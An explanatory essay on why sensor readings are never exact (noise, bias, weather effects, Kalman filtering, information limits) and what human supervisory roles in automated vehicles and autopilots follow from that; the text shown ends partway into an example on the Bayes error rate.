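# Sensor Error and Uncertainty as a Limit on Automated Control, and the Need for Human Supervision

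## What does it mean to automate control and to supervise it?

An automated control system keeps a physical quantity where people want it by measuring that quantity and acting on the result, without a person working the controls. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and an autopilot does it for the altitude of an aircraft. Larger systems that rely more on software, such as drones and self-driving cars, are called cyber-physical systems. All of these systems depend on sensors, and no sensor gives an exact reading. People often argue that a person therefore has to supervise the machine. Assessing that argument first requires terms for the machine, its errors and the people around it.

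### The control loop

Adaptive cruise control, a feature of many cars, keeps a chosen distance behind the car ahead. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the driver has chosen a gap of two seconds, or 60 metres. The feature then runs through a cycle.

1. A radar at the front of the car sends out radio waves, picks up the echo from the car ahead and gives a reading: 57 metres, with the gap closing at 1 metre per second.
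2. Software combines this reading with earlier ones and with the car's own speed. The result is a state estimate, the system's best guess at the facts that matter for the next action.
3. A control rule turns the estimate into a decision. A simple rule is $a = k_1(d - d^*) + k_2\,\dot{d}$, where $a$ is the acceleration, $d$ the estimated gap, $d^*$ the wanted gap and $\dot{d}$ the rate at which the gap changes. With $k_1 = 0.1$ and $k_2 = 0.5$, the rule gives $0.1 \times (57 - 60) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -0.8$ metres per second squared, a gentle slowing.
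4. The actuators, here the engine and the brakes, carry out the decision.
5. The world changes. A tenth of a second later the car travels at 29.92 metres per second and the gap is about 56.9 metres, still shrinking but more slowly.
6. The radar takes a new reading, and the cycle starts again.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), calls this cycle See-Think-Act. Its strength is that each new reading shows how much of the deviation is left, so the rule above can correct it without information about the slope of the road or the wear of the brakes. Real machines seldom run the steps one after another, though. In the textbook's example of a small drone, software looks for objects in about 30 camera images a second but updates the map of the surroundings only about twice a second, while the flight controller issues some 200 commands a second.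 Different parts of the machine therefore act on information of different ages.

The control rule uses the estimated gap, $d$, not the true gap. If the radar reads 3 metres short, the car brakes for a shortfall that does not exist. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes more generally how noise, bias and delay in the readings distort the state estimate, and how the resulting errors affect decisions and movements.

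### Error and uncertainty

The terms for what can be wrong with a reading come from metrology, the science of measurement. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes the standard vocabulary (JCGM, 2012). The measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure, in this case the distance between the two cars. Error is the measured value minus a reference value. Technicians in a calibration laboratory can calculate the error because their reference is a standard whose value they know very closely. On the road, the reference is the true distance between the cars, which nobody knows, so the error exists but its size and sign are unknown.

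People can instead state the measurement uncertainty, which JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. They usually report a result as a value with its uncertainty, such as 57 metres, give or take 1. The error can be small even when the uncertainty is large. For example, a poor radar with an uncertainty of 5 metres may by luck give a reading with no error, but nobody would be able to tell.

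Error has two components. Noise, or random error, varies unpredictably from one reading to the next. Bias, or systematic error, stays the same across readings or drifts slowly. (Strictly, JCGM reserves the word "bias" for an estimate of the systematic error, but engineers rarely keep to that.) The difference between noise and bias explains why accuracy and precision are separate virtues. An accurate reading lies close to the true value. Precise readings lie close to one another. Suppose two sensors each measure a gap of exactly 50.0 metres five times:

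| | Sensor A (m) | Error of A (m) | Sensor B (m) | Error of B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 47.1 | −2.9 | 51.5 | +1.5 |
| Reading 2 | 47.0 | −3.0 | 48.2 | −1.8 |
| Reading 3 | 46.9 | −3.1 | 50.9 | +0.9 |
| Reading 4 | 47.0 | −3.0 | 48.8 | −1.2 |
| Reading 5 | 47.0 | −3.0 | 50.6 | +0.6 |
| Average | 47.0 | −3.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Sensor A is precise, with readings that all fall within 20 centimetres of each other, but they are all about 3 metres short of the true gap of 50.0 metres. Sensor B's readings spread over more than 3 metres, yet every one is closer to the true gap than any of A's. On the road, where the true gap is unknown, Sensor A looks better because its readings are so consistent. The readings alone are enough to judge a sensor's precision, but judging its accuracy requires another source of information about the gap. Much of the case for human supervision depends on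 whether a person can provide that information.

Uncertainty also differs in whether learning more would reduce it. Given the available inputs, aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data engineers add. Radar noise and gusts of wind are typical examples, because statistics can describe their spread but no one can predict the next value from the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the knowledge built into a model, and more or better data could reduce it. For instance, a car's software may contain only a rough figure for the grip between tyre and road, or its designers may have trained it on very few pictures of snow. The border between the two kinds depends on how engineers frame the problem. Khan and colleagues point out that changeable weather counts as aleatoric when the concern is its variation, and as epistemic when the designers modelled or tested it too little.

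### Supervisory control

The idea of a person supervising a machine instead of steering it developed in work on remote-controlled equipment. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, focusing on how people supervise partly autonomous machines. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in the workshop report *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, gave the definition that is still used. In supervisory control, a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators, while one or more people set the starting conditions, monitor the system, and adjust it from time to time. Their examples include power plants and modern aircraft. Adaptive cruise control also fits the definition, since the driver sets a two-second gap and the software maintains it.

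Sheridan and Hennessy also concluded that such systems can never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. Someone has to tell a driverless taxi where to go, but that doesn't mean someone has to check its radar along the way. Forty years later, Gammelli and colleagues define autonomy by the absence of direct outside guidance, and they argue that robots in open surroundings cannot rely on continuous human supervision to handle every surprise. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish setting goals from checking the system, which is the task that sensor error affects.

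### Four human roles

Checking can mean very different jobs. They differ in when the person acts, and in who has to notice that something is wrong.

An approver agrees to each action before the machine carries it out. Nobody could do this for the spacing between two cars, which requires a new decision every tenth of a second, so people approve larger steps instead. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the vehicle engineers' standard for describing automated driving, gives the example of a feature that overtakes a slower vehicle on a motorway once the person in the driver's seat has activated it. The person decides on the manoeuvre, and the machine handles every movement within it. An approver can prevent a bad action altogether, but the machine has to wait for approval.

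A person who watches a machine continuously lets it act and steps in when it acts wrongly. SAE International uses "supervise" in this sense, to cover monitoring the driving automation feature, responding to its inappropriate actions and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. In the standard's example, adaptive cruise control stops keeping its distance in a curve without sounding an alarm, and the driver notices and brakes. This supervision is valuable because a person with a separate view of the road can catch a failure that the machine has not detected.

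Someone on call may attend to other things until the machine issues a request. SAE International calls the necessary state of mind "receptivity" and compares it to hearing a fire alarm or a telephone without having watched it. If one radar on an automated car fails, for example, the system detects the failure, alerts the person in the driver's seat, slows the car, and keeps driving for several seconds so that the person has time to take the wheel. Engineers call this transfer of control a takeover. Someone on call can also be far away. In another of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. This is remote assistance rather than remote driving because the vehicle still does all the driving.

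The on-call role, unlike the watcher's, depends on the machine first detecting a problem, as it did in both examples. A radar that steadily reads 3 metres short, with no sign of a fault, triggers no request. The standard requires people on call to respond to evident failures even without an alert, such as a burst tyre that drags the car to one side. It does not require them to notice a fault that gives no such cue, and a biased reading often gives none.

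A reviewer examines records after an event such as a crash, and can then have a sensor recalibrated, the software changed or a whole fleet taken off the road before the next one. The driving standard does not include reviewers in its list of users, which covers people with a role in the trip itself: drivers, passengers, people ready to take over, dispatchers and remote assistants. Reviewers depend on recordings, and if those come only from the suspect sensor, they too may miss a steady bias.

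### Cars, driverless vehicles and the autopilot

The best-known scheme for sorting machines by the human role they require is the set of driving levels in the same standard. SAE International divides the moment-to-moment work of driving, which excludes choosing the destination, into two jobs. One is controlling steering and speed, and the other is watching the road and responding to it. A third job, the fallback, arises when something fails or when the vehicle is about to leave its operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and tasks its makers designed the system for.

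| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Human role during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Continuous watcher who also drives |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Continuous watcher |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person ready to take over | On call |
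| 4, high | System | System | System | None required; remote assistants may be on call |
| 5, full | System | System | System | As level 4, but wherever a person could drive |

Adaptive cruise control is level 1, and adding automatic steering makes it level 2. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the lower half of the table with the rule of thumb that a person who has to pay attention is still driving. Emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. Driverless taxis are level 4. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state by itself, which the standard calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable stop, on the shoulder if the vehicle can get there and otherwise in its lane.

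The levels apply to a feature while it is in use, so one car can offer several. They describe the job that the design assigns to a person, so a driver who looks at a phone with cruise control on still has the job of watching, even while neglecting it. The levels do not rank sensors. One of the standard's examples of an automated vehicle stays on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and such narrow conditions prevent many of the errors a sensor could make.

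An aircraft autopilot falls outside the driving levels but is a form of supervisory control. The pilots set an altitude and a heading, the autopilot works the control surfaces, and the pilots continuously monitor the instruments. They are also on call, because the autopilot may disconnect with a warning and leave them to fly by hand. A driver can see the car ahead without relying on sensors, but pilots in cloud know their airspeed and altitude chiefly from instruments. Some of the same sensors may feed the autopilot, so a sensor error could affect both.

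### From inexact sensors to human supervision

Does imperfect sensing make human supervision necessary, and if so, in which role? Sensor readings are never exact, and an automated controller has little else to act on, but supervision is necessary only if three further conditions hold. First, the error has to matter, and often it does not. A car that follows at 61 metres when the driver chose 60 is in no danger. Second, the machine has to be unable to detect the trouble, or unable to reach a safe state once it has. Third, the person has to contribute something the machine lacks, and do so in time to help.

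Level 4 contradicts the conclusion that automated control needs human supervision, since it assigns the fallback to the machine and requires nobody to watch. But Level 4 is a definition, and showing that a given vehicle meets it takes evidence. The choice of human role depends largely on how sensors fail. If they mostly fail in ways the machine can recognise, someone on call may be enough, or nobody at all. Failures the machine can't recognise are a reason to have someone watch continuously, but only if people can watch a machine for hours and still catch the one wrong reading.

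## Why is no sensor reading exact?

Whether a machine can recognise bad readings depends partly on what causes them, and even a sensor in perfect working order is never exact. ISO's *JCGM 100 series*, an introduction to the international guides on measurement, opens with the example of two people who measure the same product with the same ruler on different days. They will probably get different results, because a metal ruler expands in a warm room and one person may have better eyesight. Electronic sensors do not depend on eyesight, but temperature still affects them, and they have several sources of error that a ruler does not.

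### Error and true values in the GUM

The main guide in that series is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call the GUM after its subtitle, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. According to JCGM, neither noise nor bias ever disappears entirely. Taking more readings reduces noise but doesn't remove all of it. People can correct a bias once they recognise its cause, but the correction depends on other measurements, which are also inexact. In JCGM's example, a voltmeter draws a little current from the circuit and so changes the voltage it measures. A technician can calculate the change and correct for it, but only by using values for the meter and the circuit that are also uncertain. Calibration has the same limit, because nobody knows the exact value of the reference standard. An unrecognised bias is worse, because it adds to the error without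 being included in the stated uncertainty.

Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on how the sensor is used. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of an electronic compass, which responds to steel in a building as well as to magnetic north. The steel causes a constant bias while the compass stays in one spot, but on a robot driving through the building, the bias changes from room to room and can look like noise.

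A reading can also be inexact because the measurand, the quantity being measured, is loosely defined. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is precise enough for a measurement to the nearest millimetre, but for one to the nearest micrometre the definition must also specify the temperature and pressure, because the bar's length depends on them. The gap between two cars is much more loosely defined. It could end at the bumper, the number plate or the tow bar, so the description fits a range of distances perhaps 10 centimetres wide, which even a perfect radar could not narrow.

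Metrologists disagree about whether a measured quantity has a single true value. Kacker (2018), in *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, argues that no description lists everything that affects a quantity, so every ordinary measurand has a range of true values. If so, it is not strictly correct to say that an interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The JCGM vocabulary describes one approach that treats the true value as unique but unknowable, and another that accepts a set of true values. The GUM takes a position between these, treating the value as "essentially unique" when the vagueness of the quantity's definition is negligible compared with the other uncertainties.

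The dispute revived after JCGM described uncertainty in 2023 as doubt about "the true value". Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) object in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that this wording fits only measurands with a single value, which most everyday measurands lack. They belong to the JCGM working group that maintains the vocabulary but write in their own names. They would rather generalise the GUM's older definition, which refers to the spread of values that people could reasonably attribute to the measurand and does not mention a true value.

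Little of this matters for building a controller. JCGM points out in the GUM that both approaches lead to the same numbers. The 10 centimetres of vagueness hardly matter when the radar's uncertainty is a metre, though they would matter for a robot that has to plug a charging cable into the car.

### Uncertainty budgets

To find the uncertainty of a result, people draw up an uncertainty budget, a list of the separate components with a size for each. JCGM expresses every component as a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread around the average. Some of these figures come from repeated readings, and others come from data sheets, calibration certificates or experience. If the components are independent, their squares add:

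$$u_c = \sqrt{(c_1u_1)^2 + (c_2u_2)^2 + \dots}$$

Here $u_c$ is the combined uncertainty, each $u$ is one component, and each $c$ is how much the result changes when the corresponding input changes by one unit.

The GUM calculates the combined uncertainty for a digital voltmeter measuring a little under one volt. The average of repeated readings has an uncertainty of 12 microvolts. One to two years after calibration, the manufacturer's specification allows a further error of up to 15 microvolts in either direction. If every value within those limits is equally likely, the standard deviation of this error is $15/\sqrt{3}$, or 8.7 microvolts. The combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{12^2 + 8.7^2}$, or about 15 microvolts, which is less than the sum of 20.7 because independent errors often partly cancel.

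Because the components are squared before they are added, the largest one affects the total most. Halving the 12 microvolts would reduce the total to 10.6 microvolts, while halving the 8.7 would only reduce it to 12.8. Engineers therefore gain little from improving a part of the sensor that already contributes little error.

The formula fails when components of the uncertainty share a cause. JCGM describes a laboratory that calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, then connects them in series. The formula would give a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohms, but the correct figure is 1 ohm because the standard's error is the same in all ten resistors. Several sensors on one machine can share an error in the same way.

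### Light, heat and rounding

Some components of the budget come from physics that no manufacturer can change. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If an average of $N$ photons reach a camera pixel during an exposure, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

Photons arrive at random, so even a flawless camera's count of them varies. This variation, called shot noise, is 10% of the signal at 100 photons and 1% at 10,000. A camera can collect more photons at night with a longer exposure, but then moving objects blur. Shot noise also affects lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, so a wall twice as far away returns a quarter of the photons and the relative noise doubles.

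Heat adds noise in the electronics, where the random motion of electrons produces a small fluctuating voltage across any resistor:

$$v = \sqrt{4kTRB}$$

In this formula, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin), $T$ is the absolute temperature, $R$ is the resistance and $B$ is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the circuit lets through. At room temperature, a 1,000-ohm resistor in a circuit with a bandwidth of 100 megahertz produces about 41 microvolts of noise. Halving the absolute temperature reduces the noise by only 29%. Narrowing the bandwidth also reduces it, but makes the circuit slower to respond.

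The sensor then rounds the signal to the nearest digital step. The true signal can lie anywhere within half a step of the displayed value, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{12}} \approx 0.29\,q$$

where $q$ is the size of the step. A scale that displays whole grams has a rounding uncertainty of 0.29 grams. JCGM warns that this remains even if every repeated reading is identical. Perfect agreement may only mean that the noise is too small to move the display to the next step.

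### Measuring distance by time or by angle

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors measure distance by timing an echo. The distance is $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of the wave and $t$ is the round-trip time. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a timing error of 1 nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. An accuracy of 2 centimetres requires timing to about 0.13 nanoseconds.

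Sound is slow enough to time easily, but its speed depends on the air temperature. A parking sensor that assumes 343 metres per second, the speed at 20 °C, overestimates distances by almost 4% at 0 °C, or 7 centimetres for a wall 2 metres away. Gammelli and colleagues note that some materials also reflect sound in a way that makes a sonar overestimate the distance. Errors from these materials all go in one direction, so the usual assumption that noise is symmetric around zero is wrong for them.

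A stereo camera measures distance by angle instead. It has two lenses side by side, and software finds the same object in both images. The closer the object, the more its position differs between the images. This shift is $s = fb/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the distance between the lenses (the baseline) and $Z$ the distance to the object. A small matching error $\delta$ then causes a depth error of about

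$$\Delta Z = \frac{Z^2\,\delta}{f\,b}$$

A stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.3 metres and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel has a depth error of about 8 centimetres at 10 metres, where the shift between its two images is 30 pixels. At 50 metres the shift is only 6 pixels, so the same matching error causes a depth error of about 2 metres. At 100 metres the depth error exceeds 8 metres. A wider baseline reduces the error in proportion, but the width of the car limits how wide the baseline can be.

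Gammelli and colleagues report that the error of indoor depth cameras also grows with the square of the distance, from millimetres at 1 metre to several centimetres at their maximum range of about 5 metres. A single accuracy figure for such a sensor means little without the distance at which it applies.

### Drift and slow response

Sensors also change over time as parts wear and electronics age, which is why the voltmeter's specification depends on the time since its last calibration. Drift is a particular problem for inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation so that software can calculate a vehicle's position. The software uses the vehicle's estimated orientation to subtract gravity from the measured acceleration. An orientation error of 0.1 degrees leaves about 0.017 metres per second squared of gravity in the result. A constant acceleration error $a$ produces a position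 error of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, so the calculated position is almost 1 metre wrong after 10 seconds and 31 metres wrong after a minute. Gammelli and colleagues mention high-quality gyroscopes that drift by only about 0.1 degrees in six hours, but these are expensive. Most vehicles instead correct the drift regularly with satellite positioning or cameras.

A slow sensor can be wrong even without noise or ageing. Many thermometers close a fixed fraction of the gap between their reading and the true temperature each second. After a sudden change, the remaining error is $e^{-t/\tau}$ of the original gap, where $t$ is the time since the change and $\tau$ is the sensor's time constant. The error is 37% of the original gap after one time constant and 5% after three. If the temperature keeps rising at a steady rate $r$, the reading settles at $r\tau$ below the true temperature. A thermometer with a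 time constant of 5 seconds, in a liquid that warms by 0.4 °C per second, therefore settles at 2 °C too low while the warming continues.

### Why averaging stops helping

Averaging is the obvious remedy for noise. With $n$ independent readings, the noise of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise of a single reading. A constant bias $b$ stays in the average in full. The typical size of the total error, known as the root-mean-square error, is

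$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

For a sensor with a noise of 1 metre and a bias of 0.5 metres, this gives:

| Readings averaged | Noise left (m) | Bias left (m) | Root-mean-square error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging four readings removes more than a third of the error, but going from 100 to 10,000 removes almost none. The average of 100 readings is steady to about 10 centimetres but still half a metre wrong, so it is misleading in the same way as a precise but biased sensor.

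Controllers on moving machines rarely have time to average 100 readings. At ten readings per second, that takes 10 seconds, during which a gap closing at 1 metre per second shrinks by 10 metres. Successive readings may also not be independent, and averaging then reduces the noise more slowly than the formula predicts. Estimates of the noise are themselves rough when they come from few readings. JCGM calculates that a standard deviation based on ten readings is uncertain by 24%. More elaborate processing can account for the movement, but it needs outside information to remove the bias.

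### Sensors in rain, fog and snow

Weather weakens the signal between the sensor and the target. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. A lidar pulse crosses the air twice, so a target at that distance returns $0.05^2$, or one four-hundredth, of the light it would return in clear air. The noise in the electronics stays the same, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls sharply. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) describes this ratio as key to a lidar's maximum range, and adds that manufacturers measure the range on their data sheets in different ways, which makes products hard to compare.

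*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful outdoor test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office. From January 2022 to March 2024, radars, lidars and cameras at one site observed fixed targets up to 250 metres away while instruments at several points measured the weather. The published analysis covers one device of each type on a few selected days.

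Lidar and radar readings varied even on calm, overcast days. The brightness of the lidar echo had a standard deviation of about 2% for a target 37 metres away and 9% for one at 49 metres. The radar signal from the steadiest target varied by about 1 decibel, or roughly 25%. The variation reached 6.7 decibels for a target at 196 metres, perhaps because wind or temperature moved the target slightly.

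Heavy rain had a much larger effect. During a downpour of more than 100 millimetres per hour, with some hail, the radar echo from a target at 175 metres fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its strength, and the target almost disappeared. Across that day's rain, the radar echo lost about 0.16 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain per hour. The lidar echo also weakened in the downpour, but its strength had no clear relation to the rain rate in the lighter rain later that day.

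Water on the equipment often affected the readings as much as water in the air. Droplets on the camera's window sometimes made images taken in rain of less than 7 millimetres per hour less sharp than those taken in much heavier rain. In fog, the radar echo kept weakening through the morning although visibility stayed about the same, which Smith and colleagues attribute to water that collected on the sensor and the targets. All three types of sensor took time to recover after the heavy rain. On the road, dirt and frost can also cover a sensor. Wipers and heaters help, but wiping may wear the surface over time.

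These results qualify the common claim that radar works well in bad weather. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review, describes radar as relatively unaffected by rain and able to maintain its performance in fog. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, from the same year, ranks radar as generally the most robust sensor in poor visibility but notes that intense rain causes false echoes at short range. Radar copes better than lidar in most bad weather, but a hundredfold loss of signal is still large.

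Published figures for lidar vary widely with the severity of the weather. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which rain of 45 millimetres per hour shortened the distance at which a lidar could recognise objects by about 30% and removed 45% of the valid measurement points. Fog reduced the range by roughly 25%, but when visibility was 50 metres, the lidar registered nothing beyond 20 metres. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, another 2026 review, reports that rain of only 2 millimetres per hour can cut a lidar's visibility range from 2 kilometres to 1.2 kilometres. That is far beyond the 220-metre range of the lidar in the British test, so light rain matters mainly for faint targets. Lee (2026), in *Reading the Fog*, analysed two recordings from real vehicles in heavy fog and estimated a maximum detection range of only 17 to 19 metres, which a car at 50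 km/h covers in about 1.3 seconds.

Reduced range causes a different kind of error from noise in a distance measurement, because the sensor gives no reading for an object it cannot detect. Software may interpret the missing reading as an empty road. Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range falls from 100 metres to 20 in heavy rain. Unless the vehicle allows for this loss, it will wrongly treat the road beyond 20 metres as clear.

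Tests on recorded drives are harder to interpret than tests with fixed targets, because the traffic changes along with the weather. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) evaluates software that finds objects in lidar data from two collections of winter drives, and reports that detection could improve as snowfall became heavier. It attributes the improvement to other differences between the recordings, mainly in how hard the objects were to detect. Snowflakes still hide objects and create false points, but a good detection score in a snowstorm may only mean that the cars in that recording were easy to find.

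Smith and colleagues doubt that a single weather measurement can be used to set a limit, such as a maximum rain rate, above which a vehicle should no longer trust a sensor. Even with five rain instruments on their site, the rain rate was uncertain by up to about 20 millimetres per hour in the heaviest rain, and a vehicle on the road would have much coarser weather data. The rain rate also doesn't measure droplets on the sensor's window. Smith and colleagues conclude that the vehicle itself has to assess how well its sensors are working.

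## Why can processing not recover the exact truth from sensor data?

A car that has a tenth of a second before its next decision cannot average 100 readings first. Controllers instead use methods that revise an estimate each time a reading arrives and allow for movement since the last one. These methods produce much more accurate estimates than plain averaging does from the same sensor. Some error still remains, and several theorems show that no computer or program can reduce it below a certain limit.

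### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Take an example from Gammelli and colleagues, in which a robot has to work out whether it is in room A or room B. Its software starts with a probability of 3/4 for room A. The camera then takes a picture, $I$, which has a probability of 3/4 if the robot is in room A and 1/2 if it is in room B. The revised probability of room A is

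$$p(A\mid I)=\frac{p(I\mid A)\,p(A)}{p(I\mid A)\,p(A)+p(I\mid B)\,p(B)}=\frac{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34}{\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14}=\frac{9}{11}$$

or about 82%. In betting terms, the picture multiplies the odds on room A by 1.5, from 3 to 1 up to 4.5 to 1, because it is 1.5 times as likely in room A as in room B. Ten such pictures would raise the probability to 99.4% if their errors were independent. Ten copies of the same picture would count only once. If the two rooms looked identical, every picture would multiply the odds by 1, and the probability would stay at 75% however long the robot looked.

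The state of a moving robot changes between readings, so the software alternates between two steps, in a procedure called the Bayes filter. The prediction step spreads the probabilities out to allow for the ways the robot may have moved. The correction step then applies Bayes' rule to the new reading:

$$b_t^-(x)=\int b_{t-1}(x')\,p(x\mid x',u_t)\,dx'$$

$$b_t(x)=\eta\,b_t^-(x)\,p(z_t\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a possible state at time $t$, $x'$ a possible state one step earlier, $u_t$ the command to the motors, and $z_t$ the reading. The belief $b$ assigns a probability to every possible state, and the minus sign marks the belief before the new reading. The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

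The filter needs a model of the robot's movement, a model of its sensor, and a starting belief. It also assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Even when all of this is correct, the filter produces a spread of possible states, which shrinks to a single state only if the readings and the models rule out all the others.

### The Kalman filter

The integral in the prediction step is hard to calculate for most systems. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman published a special case that needs only simple arithmetic. It applies when the movement and the sensor follow linear equations and all the noise follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, of known width. The belief is then always a bell curve too, so the estimate, $m$, and the variance of its error, $P$, describe it completely. The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

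Suppose a cart on a track moves a random distance between readings of its position. The movement has an average of zero and a variance of 1 square metre, and the sensor's noise also has a variance of 1 square metre. The filter repeats four steps.

1. It predicts the new position. The average movement is zero, so the estimate stays the same, but the variance grows to $P^- = P + 1$.
2. It calculates the gain, $K = P^-/(P^- + 1)$, which is the weight of the new reading.
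3. It moves the estimate towards the reading $z$, to $m + K(z - m)$.
4. It reduces the variance to $(1 - K)P^-$.

If the estimate is 10 metres, the gain 0.618 and the new reading 12 metres, the new estimate is about 11.2 metres. With no earlier knowledge, the filter takes the first reading as its estimate and continues from there:

| Reading | Variance before (m²) | Gain | Variance after (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
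| 1 | (no estimate) | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 1.619 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 1,000 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The variance stops falling after about five readings. From then on, each reading removes as much uncertainty as the next movement adds, so $P = (P+1)/(P+2)$, which gives $P = (\sqrt5 - 1)/2$, or about 0.62. The typical error is the square root of that, 0.79 metres, compared with 1 metre for a single reading. If the cart stood still, the variance would shrink towards zero with more readings, but old readings go out of date because the cart moves.

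No other method has a smaller average squared error for this cart than the Kalman filter. If the noise does not follow a bell curve, the filter is still the best method that uses a weighted sum of the readings, though more complicated methods may beat it.

The variances in the table depend only on the assumed noise levels, not on the readings, so an engineer could calculate them all before the cart starts to move. The filter will therefore report a variance of 0.62 even if the sensor has become much worse. If water on the sensor raised its noise variance from 1 to 4 and nobody changed the settings, the true error variance would be 1.96, more than three times the reported figure. The reported variance also doesn't account for a constant bias, which filtering doesn't remove any more than averaging does.

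### The Cramér-Rao bound

The Cramér-Rao bound, which Harald Cramér and C. R. Rao derived independently in the 1940s, applies to any unbiased way of estimating a fixed quantity. A method is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. The variance of such an estimate $\hat\theta$ of a true value $\theta$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\ge\frac{1}{\mathcal I(\theta)},\qquad \mathcal I(\theta)=E\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(z\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

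The Fisher information $\mathcal I$ measures how strongly the probabilities of the readings change when the true value changes slightly. For $n$ independent readings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $n/\sigma^2$, so the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be less than $\sigma^2/n$. The average of the readings already has this variance, so no unbiased method can reduce the noise further.

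Biased methods can have less error than the bound allows. A program that always answers "50 metres" has zero variance, and is right whenever the gap is 50 metres. More useful methods shift the estimate towards values that prior knowledge makes likely. A Bayesian version of the bound covers these methods by adding the information in the prior knowledge to the information in the reading. For the wandering cart, the prediction contributes $1/1.618$ and the reading contributes 1. The total is 1.618, so the smallest possible error variance is $1/1.618$, or 0.618, which the Kalman filter achieves exactly.

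The bound also holds only if the range of possible readings does not depend on the true value. Suppose a sensor's errors are spread evenly between 1 metre too low and 1 metre too high. The average of 100 readings then has a typical error of 5.8 centimetres, while the midpoint between the highest and lowest readings has a typical error of 1.4 centimetres. Engineers who know the exact shape of the noise can therefore sometimes do much better than averaging, but the error never reaches zero with a finite number of readings.

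### The data-processing inequality

Another theorem limits how much information any calculation can extract from sensor data. The mutual information between a state and a reading is the average amount by which the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be in the left or the right lane, and a sensor reports the correct lane 90% of the time. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the reading and 0.47 bits after it, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

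If $X$ is the state, $Z$ the reading and $Y$ anything that software calculates from the reading, then

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

Software can lose information. A bug that reverses one answer in ten would reduce the accuracy from 90% to 82% and the information from 0.53 bits to 0.32 bits. No program can raise the information above 0.53 bits.

The inequality holds when the software has no other source of information about the state. A map, an earlier reading or a second sensor would add information, and the limit would then apply to all the inputs together. Prior knowledge is another such input. For example, when software sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate, the added detail comes from other plates in its training data and can be wrong for this one.

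The inequality limits only the amount of information, so processing can still make data easier to use. A list of pedestrians contains less information than the camera image it came from, but a controller can act on the list directly. Better software often improves perception because it loses less of the image's information. The same limit applies to a person who sees only the image. A human supervisor can overcome it only with knowledge or observations that the machine lacks.

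### The Bayes error rate

When a machine has to sort things into categories, the lowest share of mistakes that any rule can achieve with the available readings is called the Bayes error rate. Suppose that 70% of the objects lying on a certain road are plastic bags and 30% are rocks. Of the bags, 60% return a weak radar echo, 30% a medium one and 10% a strong one. For rocks the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. Out of 100 objects:

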